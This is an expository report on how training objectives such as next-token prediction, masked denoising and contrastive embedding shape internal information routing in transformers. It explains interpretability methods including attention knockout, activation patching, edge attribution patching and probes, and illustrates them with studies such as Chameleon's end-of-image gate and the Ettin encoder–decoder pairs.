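# How Training Objectives Change Internal Routing in Similar Neural Networks

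## Internal routing and how it is measured

Internal routing is the path of input positions, layers and connections that carries information through a neural network to its output. Two networks of nearly the same design can reach the same answer by different paths. One suspected cause is the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes.

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with two models that interpret pictures. Chameleon-7B was trained from scratch to produce both images and text, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B started as a language model and produces only text. Given ImageNet pictures with a simple sentence to complete, Chameleon scored 0.46 and LLaVA 0.50. Blocking the flow of information to the text from a single token, the end-of-image marker, reduced Chameleon's score to 0.01 but LLaVA's only to 0.45.

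### Inside a transformer

Both models are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words for text and small patches or codes for images, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

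$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention part and $m$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. This running vector is the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so any component can pick up what any earlier component wrote. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, the logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

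An MLP layer processes each position separately. Each attention layer has several heads, which copy information between positions. Each head computes a weight $A_{rc}$, the share that position $r$ takes from position $c$. No other part of the network moves information between positions, so information from a picture can reach a word about it only through attention. In next-token predictors, a causal mask sets $A_{rc}$ to zero whenever $c$ comes after $r$, so the fifth token can draw only on the first five.

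This report uses "routing" in a different sense from work on mixture-of-experts models, where a small gate sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs. Internal routing, as the term is used here, also occurs in networks without experts.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour. A well-known example comes from the language model GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced most of this behaviour to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

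Six families of training objective recur in the comparisons:

- Next-token prediction raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it.
- Denoising damages the input, with random noise for images or mask symbols for text, and trains the network to restore it.
- Contrastive embedding gives matching items, such as a picture and its caption, similar vectors and mismatched items dissimilar ones.
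- Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on example responses, usually by next-token prediction.
- Preference optimization raises the probability of answers that a judge preferred over the answers that the judge rejected.
- Reinforcement learning scores outputs that the model itself produces and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Attention knockout

The most direct way to test a path is to cut it. Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout for prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a language model should continue with "Apple". The experimenter first records the probability of the right answer. Next comes the choice of a reading position $r$, here the last token, where the prediction forms, and a position $c$ to block, here a token of "Beats Music". In every head $j$ of the chosen layers, the mask entry for that pair becomes

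$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,\,j} = -\infty$$

which softmax turns into an attention weight of zero. The experimenter then runs the prompt again and compares the two probabilities.

Geva and colleagues blocked attention in nine layers at a time in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and five at a time in the 28-layer GPT-J. Cutting the last position off from the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words ("is owned by") lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

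This is causal evidence, which a map of attention weights cannot supply. In the Mary-and-John circuit, Wang and colleagues found heads that attend to the names just as the name movers do but lower the score of the correct name, so the two kinds look alike on an attention map. A knockout can show that a direct link matters, but it doesn't identify what information travels along that link. Information can also travel indirectly through a third position, so a knockout that has no effect does not prove that the blocked position was irrelevant.

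### Activation patching

Where a knockout removes everything that passes along a link, activation patching exchanges one piece of information for another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, for instance the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value.
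3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", preferably by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The patch can go in either direction. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the altered one, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ the score on $a$ when component $M$ has the value it takes on $a'$. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define the two effects as

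$$\text{necessity} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If patching one MLP layer from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run lowers the difference from 4 to 1, that layer has a necessity score of 3 out of a possible 8.

The two scores can disagree. If an output requires both of two components, breaking either one destroys the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. If either component is enough to produce the output, restoring one recovers the behaviour, but breaking one has no effect. Restoring a late component can also rescue the answer even when earlier steps were essential, because its clean value already contains the results of those steps. A sufficient component therefore doesn't necessarily compute the answer alone. Patching also detects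 only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses components that respond to shared features, such as both prompts being English sentences about a landmark.

### Edge attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component or connection, and GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all their effects at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the score as

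$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean prompt $s$ and the corrupted prompt $s'$, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss at the input of $v$. One of their tasks pairs "The keys on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is". The loss falls as the model more strongly favours verbs that agree with the subject of the clean prompt.

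A gradient at a single point can mislead. Imagine a network with one internal number $z$ and the loss $\max(0, 1-z)$. The clean value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, so corruption raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the loss is flat at $z=2$, the gradient there is zero, and EAP scores the connection as worthless. Hanna and colleagues therefore added integrated gradients, which average the gradient over $m$ points between the corrupted and the clean input. The result is EAP-IG:

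$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

with $s$ and $s'$ now standing for the token vectors of the two prompts. With $m=5$, the toy network has gradients of −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0 along the way. Their average is −0.4, and multiplying by the change of −2 gives 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

The connections with the largest scores form the candidate circuit. To test it, the experimenter gives every connection outside the circuit its corrupted value and computes the circuit's faithfulness, $(c-b')/(b-b')$, where $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts and $c$ is the circuit's score. A value near 1 means that the circuit is sufficient to reproduce the full model's performance. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1% to 2% of the connections and keep at least 85% of the full model's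 performance. Each connection's score approximates how necessary that connection is, but neither these scores nor faithfulness shows that the circuit is the only one that would pass.

### Self-repair and unstable circuits

All these interventions assume that the rest of the network keeps working as before, but often it does not. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads that had been idle began to copy the name. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in a model with 7 billion parameters, where a later attention layer became more important after an earlier one was disabled.

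In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure such repair by comparing a head's contribution to the correct logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have repaired 0.3. They found that repair is incomplete and varies greatly between prompts. Perhaps 30% of it comes from the normalization step, which rescales the residual stream once the head's output is missing, rather than from backup heads.

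Repair, in which downstream components compensate for a knockout, can reverse the ranking of heads by necessity. In the Mary-and-John circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtained a necessity score of 0.74 for the backup heads and 0.14 for the name movers. When they prevented compensation by holding downstream components at their normal values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60. Repair also affects comparisons between models. If only one of two models has a backup head, a knockout will make their routing look different even where the undisturbed routes are the same.

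The circuit a search finds also depends on the prompts and method used. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search in the same model. The resulting circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for a stable circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG and a rival method on the same tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

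Studies conflict on how much a prompt's wording affects the circuit found. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 between circuits after paraphrasing the prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found almost no overlap between two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement, a task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. Wu and colleagues also compared circuits for individual prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues compared averages over whole datasets, which may hide differences between groups of prompts.

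An overlap of 0.5 between two models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits found in each model overlap when the prompts change. High overlap can also be misleading, because two models may share the general-purpose parts that every task needs and still differ in the steps specific to one task. Li and Subramani found that disabling another task's EAP-IG circuit of attention heads and MLP layers hurt a task almost as much as disabling its own, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points.

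### Probes and directions

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal states. High accuracy means that the states contain information correlated with the property, but the model may not use that information.

A steering vector $v$ is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's internal states to change its behaviour. A state $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If steering produces a behaviour, this shows that the direction can cause it, but the model may produce the same behaviour by another route without steering.

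A common way to compute such a vector is to take the average internal state over prompts with a property and subtract the average over prompts without it. The result, called the difference-in-means direction, can also serve as a probe, because projecting a new state onto it indicates which group the state resembles.

### Four confounds

Suppose the measurements are sound and two networks do route information differently. The objective is still only one possible cause. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares models that all learned by next-token prediction. Blocking early MLP layers disrupted factual recall in GPT and LLaMA models, while in Qwen models blocking early attention layers did substantial damage as well. (A second test in the same work, which severed selected layers, gave attention in Qwen only a small role.) If that difference is real,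 the choice of objective family cannot explain it. Every comparison has to deal with four other candidates:

1. Initialization. A network that starts from a trained language model inherits that model's routes, while one that starts from random numbers has to form its own. Giving both networks the same starting model removes this confound but not the others. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compare models that share a starting point, and they note that the objective and the way the model receives and fills in text still change together.
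2. Data. A new objective usually brings new training material, and further training can alter circuits even when the objective stays fixed. In the language model OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani found that different examples of a task shared the most components within the first 32 billion training tokens and fewer as pretraining went on.
3. Attention mask. The mask decides which routes exist at all. Under a causal mask, only the last image token and the positions after it can draw on the whole picture. In a model that reads in both directions, every position can.
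4. Input encoder. Chameleon receives images as codes for local visual detail, so the transformer itself has to assemble their meaning. Other models use encoders such as CLIP, whose contrastive training on captions has already brought image vectors close to language. Serra and colleagues name the encoder and the training history, alongside the objective, as likely joint causes of the contrast they found. Chameleon and LLaVA differ in their initialization, data and encoder, and share only the causal mask.

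## How the loss decides what each token position carries

A training objective shapes a network only through gradients. Whether it can change internal routing therefore depends on which predictions send a gradient to which internal states. For next-token prediction on tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t})$$

The loss mask $m_t$ is 1 if the prediction made at position $t$ counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't. It is separate from the attention mask. If a model only has to answer questions about pictures, its developer can set $m_t$ to 0 everywhere except where the model predicts the answer. A model that also has to produce pictures needs a loss on the image tokens too.

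### Which states the next-token loss trains

Let $h_t^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $L_s$ the loss on the prediction made at position $s$. Under a causal attention mask, a state can affect only the prediction at its own position and those at later positions, so its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t^{\ell}} = m_t \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t^{\ell}} + \sum_{s>t} m_s \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}$$

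The first term trains the state for the prediction at its own position, and the sum trains it to be useful to later positions that read it through attention. In the last layer the sum is zero, because there is no further layer in which other positions could read the state. Where $m_t = 1$, the last-layer state therefore has to encode the next token. Where $m_t = 0$, the last-layer state receives no gradient, and the states below it receive one only from later positions. Those lower layers can store whatever helps later predictions without also having to encode the next token.

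In this example, a picture of a red car consists of three tokens $v_1, v_2, v_3$, followed by an end-of-image token $e$, a one-token question $q$ ("Colour?") and the answer $a$ ("red"). The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Position | Can read | Has to predict | $m_t$, loss on answer only | $m_t$, loss on all tokens | Probability of target | $-\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
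| $v_2$ | $v_1, v_2$ | $v_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| $v_3$ | all image tokens | $e$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $e$ | image and $e$ | $q$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| $q$ | image, $e$ and $q$ | $a$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

When the loss covers only the answer, it totals 0.69, all of it from predicting the colour. If $v_1$ shows the bonnet, its state can hold "red" until $q$ reads it, and the loss does not favour routing the colour through $e$ first.

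With a loss on every token, the total is 5.30 and the answer accounts for 13% of it. The upper layers at $v_1$ now have to encode the next patch, perhaps a strip of road, and the colour of the car matters there only if it helps to predict that patch. Positions $v_3$ and $e$ can both read the whole picture and have no more of it to predict, but only $e$ has to predict text. If captions often follow pictures in the training data, storing a summary of the picture at $e$ lowers the loss there, and every later position can read that summary. This would fit the collapse that Serra and colleagues saw when they blocked Chameleon's end-of-image marker.

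The pressure on routing that this argument identifies may be weak, because a residual stream with thousands of dimensions can hold both a guess about the next patch and the colour of the car. Positions without a loss are also more constrained than the formula suggests. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) divides the training signal behind a feature into three components. Two correspond to the terms above, and the third is circuit sharing. Every position runs through the same weights, so a loss at one position also changes what the network computes at the others.

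Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much the sum over later positions matters by removing it, using "myopic" training in which no gradient flows from a prediction back to earlier positions. On a synthetic task they found clear evidence of pre-caching, in which a state holds features that are useless for its own prediction but useful later. In ordinary language modelling the evidence favoured "breadcrumbs", features that serve the current prediction and happen to help later ones too, although pre-caching increased with model size. This evidence is causal because the experiment changes the gradient itself. It suggests that in small language models with a loss on every token, most of the useful information a position carries for later ones is a by-product of its own prediction.

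### Denoising and contrastive losses

Masked language modelling, the text version of denoising, hides a random set $\mathcal{M}$ of tokens. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write its loss as

$$L = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log p(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{M}})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the sequence with placeholders for the hidden tokens. The target is now the token at the same position, and each position can read both sides. If training hides $v_2$ in the toy sequence, the last-layer state there has to encode $v_2$ itself, with $v_1$, $v_3$ and even the question and answer as evidence. The visible positions have no loss of their own in that step and learn only through $v_2$. But the hidden set changes from step to step, so no position remains a pure store.

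When training hides the answer instead, the end token $e$ also loses its privileged access to context. Position $a$ can get the colour directly from $v_1$, which may already contain information from the question. Token order is therefore no longer a reason for information about the picture to pass through $e$.

These differences in context need not lead to differences in skill. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. The causal objective predicts each example from those before it, while the masked objective uses all the others. The paper derives upper bounds on the error that shrink at the same rate for both objectives, and in its small function-learning experiments a masked model performed about as well as a GPT-2-style one. Similar scores are therefore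 weak evidence that two objectives have produced the same routes.

Contrastive training scores no token at all. The network first pools its last-layer states into one vector per text, usually by averaging them or by taking the state of the last token. An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Token*, give the standard loss, InfoNCE, for a batch of $N$ texts as

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_i^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j^{+})/\tau)}$$

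Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the vector of text $i$, $\mathbf{e}_i^{+}$ is the vector of its match (for instance, a paraphrase), sim is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how sharply the loss separates near vectors from far ones. If the batch has two texts, $\tau$ is 0.1, and a text has similarity 0.8 to its own match and 0.6 to the other text's match, then the fraction is 0.88 and the loss for that text is 0.13.

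The pooled vector has to hold everything that could distinguish its text from the others, because the model receives no later question that would identify the relevant details. The pooling method determines how this demand is spread over positions. Averaging over $T$ tokens gives every last-layer state the same gradient, $\frac{1}{T}\,\partial L/\partial \mathbf{e}$. With last-token pooling, only the final state receives a gradient directly, so all other positions are like those with $m_t = 0$.

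### One architecture, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) ran an early controlled test of such predictions in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained one six-layer architecture on the same text and from the same initial weights for next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation. For translation, they examined the encoder, which reads the source sentence. Its states feed a decoder that generates the translation, so no encoder position has a prediction of its own.

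They then estimated how much the state at each layer reveals about the word at its position:

- Under next-token prediction, this information fell from layer to layer while information about the next word rose.
- Under translation it fell much less, and the states also retained more about the word's place in the sentence.
- Under masked prediction it fell at first and recovered in the top two layers.

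All three curves fit the loss argument. The translation encoder resembles the case $m_t = 0$, where positions act as information stores. The recovery under masked prediction also makes sense, because the training recipe left a tenth of the scored tokens unchanged. Any visible word might be one of those unchanged tokens, so its state had to hold enough information to reproduce it.

States from models trained on different objectives were much further apart than states from models trained on the same objective with different random initializations. Because the researchers set the objective, this is evidence that training caused the difference. However, only the next-token model had a causal attention mask, so its difference from the other two could come from the mask or the objective. The translation and masked prediction models can be compared without this problem, although they differ in whether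 training corrupted the input.

Corrupting the input during training affects routing. Voita and colleagues blocked all other positions from reading a given word at one layer and measured how much those positions' states changed. Rare words had an extreme influence at every layer of the next-token model and in the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. This extreme influence disappeared when the researchers retrained the first two models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, even though the prediction target stayed the same.

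Later work has found the same forward-looking top layers in much larger language models. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sentences, one about a merger and one about an operation, that both end in "done". Just before that word, the two last-layer states may be close together because both have to predict nearly the same next token. The researchers compared residual-stream states with value vectors, the content that attention heads copy from one position to others. They split long documents in two and used vector similarity to match each beginning to its ending. In the deeper layers, value vectors did better than residual-stream states, which is consistent with a position passing on different information from what it uses to predict the next token. The comparison is descriptive, since the researchers varied neither the training objective nor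 the routes.

### Turning a language model into an embedding model

Contrastive fine-tuning shows what happens when a language model already trained to predict the next token is trained to summarize the text in an embedding. In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings*, Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3.2-1B with a small set of added weights and used the last token's state as the embedding. They plotted the last layer's attention from that token for the prompt "This sentence: 'a man is driving a car' belongs to the following cluster:".

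At every stage, the last token gave most of its attention to itself. After about 100 steps, the rest of its attention had shifted from the words of the prompt to "man", "driving" and "car". After 2,500 steps (20,000 according to the chart's caption), it had spread more evenly over the sequence, and the embeddings had become worse. This pattern is what we would expect if the last token summarized the sequence, but the evidence is one layer's attention map, shown for one sentence and checked on some others. Without a knockout experiment, it is unclear whether the embedding depends on the three content words.

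A larger study of the same transition suggests that most of the improvement in quality comes before the attention pattern settles. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, removed the causal mask from a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens, then trained it contrastively with averaged states. Within 100 steps, the correlation between its similarity scores and human ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.84. The share of attention that went to later tokens was 0.39 at that point and reached 0.62 only at step 3,000. In a model of the same design pretrained on only 20 billion tokens, this share stayed between 0.44 and 0.52, so the contrastive loss alone does not determine the new pattern.

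Contrastive training also changes how widely a text's token states spread. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) compared BERT, a masked language model, with GTE, an embedding model made from it by contrastive fine-tuning. In GTE, the token states of a text lay much closer to their average, especially in the later layers. The paper also scored how badly averaging hides differences between the token states of two texts, from 0 (not at all) to 1. BERT scored 0.396 and GTE 0.018. Seven of eight embedding models scored lower than the models they came from. The exception, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, scored 0.313, compared with 0.242 for the model it came from.

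The equal gradients under averaging may be the reason, since averaging preserves a feature that all positions share. Hara and colleagues propose a similar explanation but leave the cause open. Their comparison is descriptive, and the released models they used differ from their starting points in training data as well as in loss.

Such a conversion usually removes a language model's causal mask. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied some of the steps separately by training probes on two Llama models at successive stages of a recipe called LLM2Vec. The probes used the state at each position to predict a property of one word, such as whether the subject of a five-word sentence is animate.

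In the original models, the probes did badly at positions before the word in question because the causal mask prevents those positions from receiving information about later words. Bidirectional attention and masked training fixed this, but accuracy now declined at positions further after the word, and the vectors of randomly chosen words became more alike. Contrastive training restored accuracy in both directions. It started from the same weights and left the attention mask unchanged, so a change in the mask cannot explain its effect, though the new training data might. These probe results are only descriptive evidence about routing.

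After conversion, the language model's states still point towards words in its vocabulary, but these words characterize the whole text. An and colleagues passed embeddings from several converted models through the original output matrix, which contrastive training had neither used nor changed. For a text about the Noori, a 14-stringed instrument, the highest-scoring tokens included "instrument" and "string".

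### Paired encoders and decoders

The most direct evidence on lasting effects comes from models trained in pairs, each with one encoder and one decoder. In this literature, an encoder uses bidirectional attention and learns to predict masked tokens, while a decoder uses a causal mask and learns to predict the next token. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) released the Ettin suite, which has at least five such pairs, ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair share data, architecture and nearly the whole training recipe, and differ only in their objective and attention mask.

 

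The encoders won on classification and retrieval, the decoders on most generation. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on the other's objective for 50 billion tokens (less for the largest). The gap did not close:

- On MNLI, converted decoders stayed close to where they had started.
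- On MS MARCO, a retrieval test, conversion helped more. At 400 million parameters, the converted decoder reached 41.4 and the original encoder 42.2.
- On generative tasks, converted encoders fell further behind as size increased, by more than 6 points at 1 billion parameters. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the converted encoder scored 18.9 and the decoder 32.0.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters and found, as in Ettin, that masked training generally gave better text representations than next-token training. Their results differed from Ettin's when they gave 610-million-parameter models 22,000 further steps of masked training. The model first trained on next-token prediction ended up ahead of the one trained only with masking. When the total amount of training was fixed, using next-token prediction for the first quarter and masked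 training for the rest also beat masked training alone.

Weller and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two studies to scale. A model learns from every token in next-token prediction but only from the hidden ones in masked prediction, which favours next-token prediction when data are limited, and the other study pretrained on only 100 billion tokens. Both teams then trained on roughly 50 billion more tokens with the other objective, but this was half the original training in the other study and only 2.5% in Weller and colleagues' study. Later training may well close the gap if there is enough of it relative to the original training.

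Okada and colleagues extended the comparison to encoders and decoders that all received the same contrastive training after pretraining, using bidirectional attention. Encoders still beat decoders that had equally short pretraining, by 4.9 points for the smaller Japanese models and by 1.5 to 2.0 points in the other three settings, so sharing a final objective did not remove the effect of the pretraining objective. Decoders pretrained on 10 trillion tokens overtook the encoders on average, which shows that the amount or quality of pretraining can outweigh the choice of objective. The pairs were less closely matched than Ettin's because the two designs also differed in details of their attention layers.

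These suites are causal experiments on training recipes, but they mostly measure benchmark scores, which can show a lasting difference in skill but not which routes produced it. They also change the objective and the attention mask together. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) has the same problem in its comparison of an encoder and a decoder, and proposes varying the two separately, for example by training a masked-token predictor under a causal attention mask.

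## Models that generate images compared with models that only describe them

Image generators and image describers can share a causal mask, unlike the paired text encoders and decoders. Both can also be trained on next-token prediction but differ in which tokens they predict. Serra and colleagues compared six families of such models. Four are unified multimodal models, which both interpret and generate images, and the other two produce only text.

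| Model | Output | Starting point | Image encoder for interpreting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B and 34B | text and images | random weights | VQ-GAN codes |
| Emu3-8B | text and images | random weights | VQ-GAN codes |
| Janus-1.3B | text and images | DeepSeek-LLM-1.3B | SigLIP |
| VILA-U-7B | text and images | LLaMA-2-7B | codes from a SigLIP-based encoder |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | text | Qwen2-7B | SigLIP |
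| Pixtral-12B | text | Mistral Nemo 12B | Pixtral-ViT |

A VQ-GAN learns to compress a picture into discrete codes from which it can rebuild the pixels. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns by matching pictures with captions. *VILA-U* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains one encoder to do both. *Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses SigLIP to interpret pictures and separate codes to generate them.

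### Where a picture's content sits

Serra and colleagues first examined whether image and text states occupy the same region of the residual stream. They took 10,000 captioned pictures, sampled states at random image and text positions, and computed the cosine similarity between the two kinds, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Chameleon, the median stayed below 0.1 at every layer. In LLaVA, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. In Emu3, it began at 0.2 and fell towards 0, then rose in the last layer.

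They also clustered the states by position alone and scored the clusters for homogeneity, where 1 means that no cluster mixes image and text. Chameleon and Emu3 scored 1 throughout, while LLaVA began near 1 and dropped to about 0.6 in the later layers. Janus, VILA-U and Pixtral resembled LLaVA on both measures, so the ability to generate images does not by itself keep image and text states separate.

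Next they measured how the text divides its attention among the picture's positions. With $e$ as the position of the end-of-image token, the share that goes to position $c$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$f_c^{\ell} = \frac{1}{C}\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{r>e} A_{rc}^{\ell,h}$$

Here $A$ is the attention weight, $H$ is the number of heads, and $C$ makes the shares add up to 1. The prompts were 10,000 ImageNet photographs of animals, each followed by "This animal is a". In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received over 40% of the attention in layers 2 to 6 and about 10% in the middle layers. The 32nd of the 1,024 image tokens received more than 60% between layers 8 and 11, and the last image token dominated after that. In LLaVA, the end-of-image token received at most about 20%, and the rest was spread over the image.

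A position can attract attention without holding anything useful. As a probe for content, Serra and colleagues used neighbourhood overlap, which measures how often pictures with similar internal states show the same kind of animal:

$$\chi^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}^{\ell}(i)} G_{ij}$$

$\mathcal{N}^{\ell}(i)$ is the set of the $k=30$ pictures whose states at layer $\ell$ are closest to that of picture $i$, and $G_{ij}$ is 1 if pictures $i$ and $j$ have the same label and 0 otherwise. If 12 of a flamingo's 30 nearest neighbours are flamingos, that picture contributes 0.4. With 100 equally common animals, randomly chosen neighbours would give an average of about 0.01.

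In Chameleon-7B, the overlap at the end-of-image token was near 0 in the first five layers and above 0.4 from layer 9 onward. For ordinary image tokens, it peaked at about 0.2 in layer 8 and then declined. It stayed near 0 for the two image tokens that received so much attention, the 32nd and the last. LLaVA showed the opposite pattern, with overlap above 0.4 at every layer for image tokens and falling from 0.2 to below 0.1 at the end-of-image token. The high value at LLaVA's first layer comes from SigLIP, since the language model has not yet processed the image at that point.

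This probe cannot show whether a model relies on the information in a token. In Janus, the end-of-image token also carried strong class information from the earliest layers, yet blocking it changed none of the model's scores by more than 0.01.

### Blocking the end-of-image token

For the causal test, Serra and colleagues used 2,000 examples from each of four datasets. VQAv2 consists of short questions about photographs, COCO and Flickr30k require captions, and the ImageNet score is the neighbourhood overlap at the last token of the animal sentence. In one condition, they blocked all text positions from reading the end-of-image token. In the other, they blocked all text positions from reading any image token but left the end-of-image token readable.

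| Model | Blocked from the text | VQAv2 | COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
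| LLaVA | nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

When captioning images or naming animals, Chameleon depends far more on the end-of-image token than on the 1,024 image tokens before it. This is clearest in the larger model, Chameleon-34B, whose COCO score fell from 0.47 to 0.01 without the end-of-image token but only to 0.46 without the image tokens.

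Blocking just the last image token in Chameleon-7B lowered its COCO score from 0.48 to 0.32 and its VQAv2 score from 0.51 to 0.42, which is most of the drop caused by blocking all the image tokens. Serra and colleagues nevertheless describe the end-of-image token as the only special position with a significant role. The last image token held almost no class information, so its effect may come from the attention it absorbs. Blocking it shifts that attention to other positions, which could disrupt the model without removing any content.

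Emu3's results on VQAv2 are an exception to the paper's general claim of a single gate. Blocking the image tokens left a lower score (0.42) than blocking the end-of-image token (0.48). The order of the prompt may explain this. Under a causal mask, the end-of-image token summarizes the image without access to the question that follows, so it cannot select the detail the question asks about. A general summary is enough to name an animal or write a one-sentence caption, but to answer a question about the colour of a particular hat, the model may need to use the image tokens directly.

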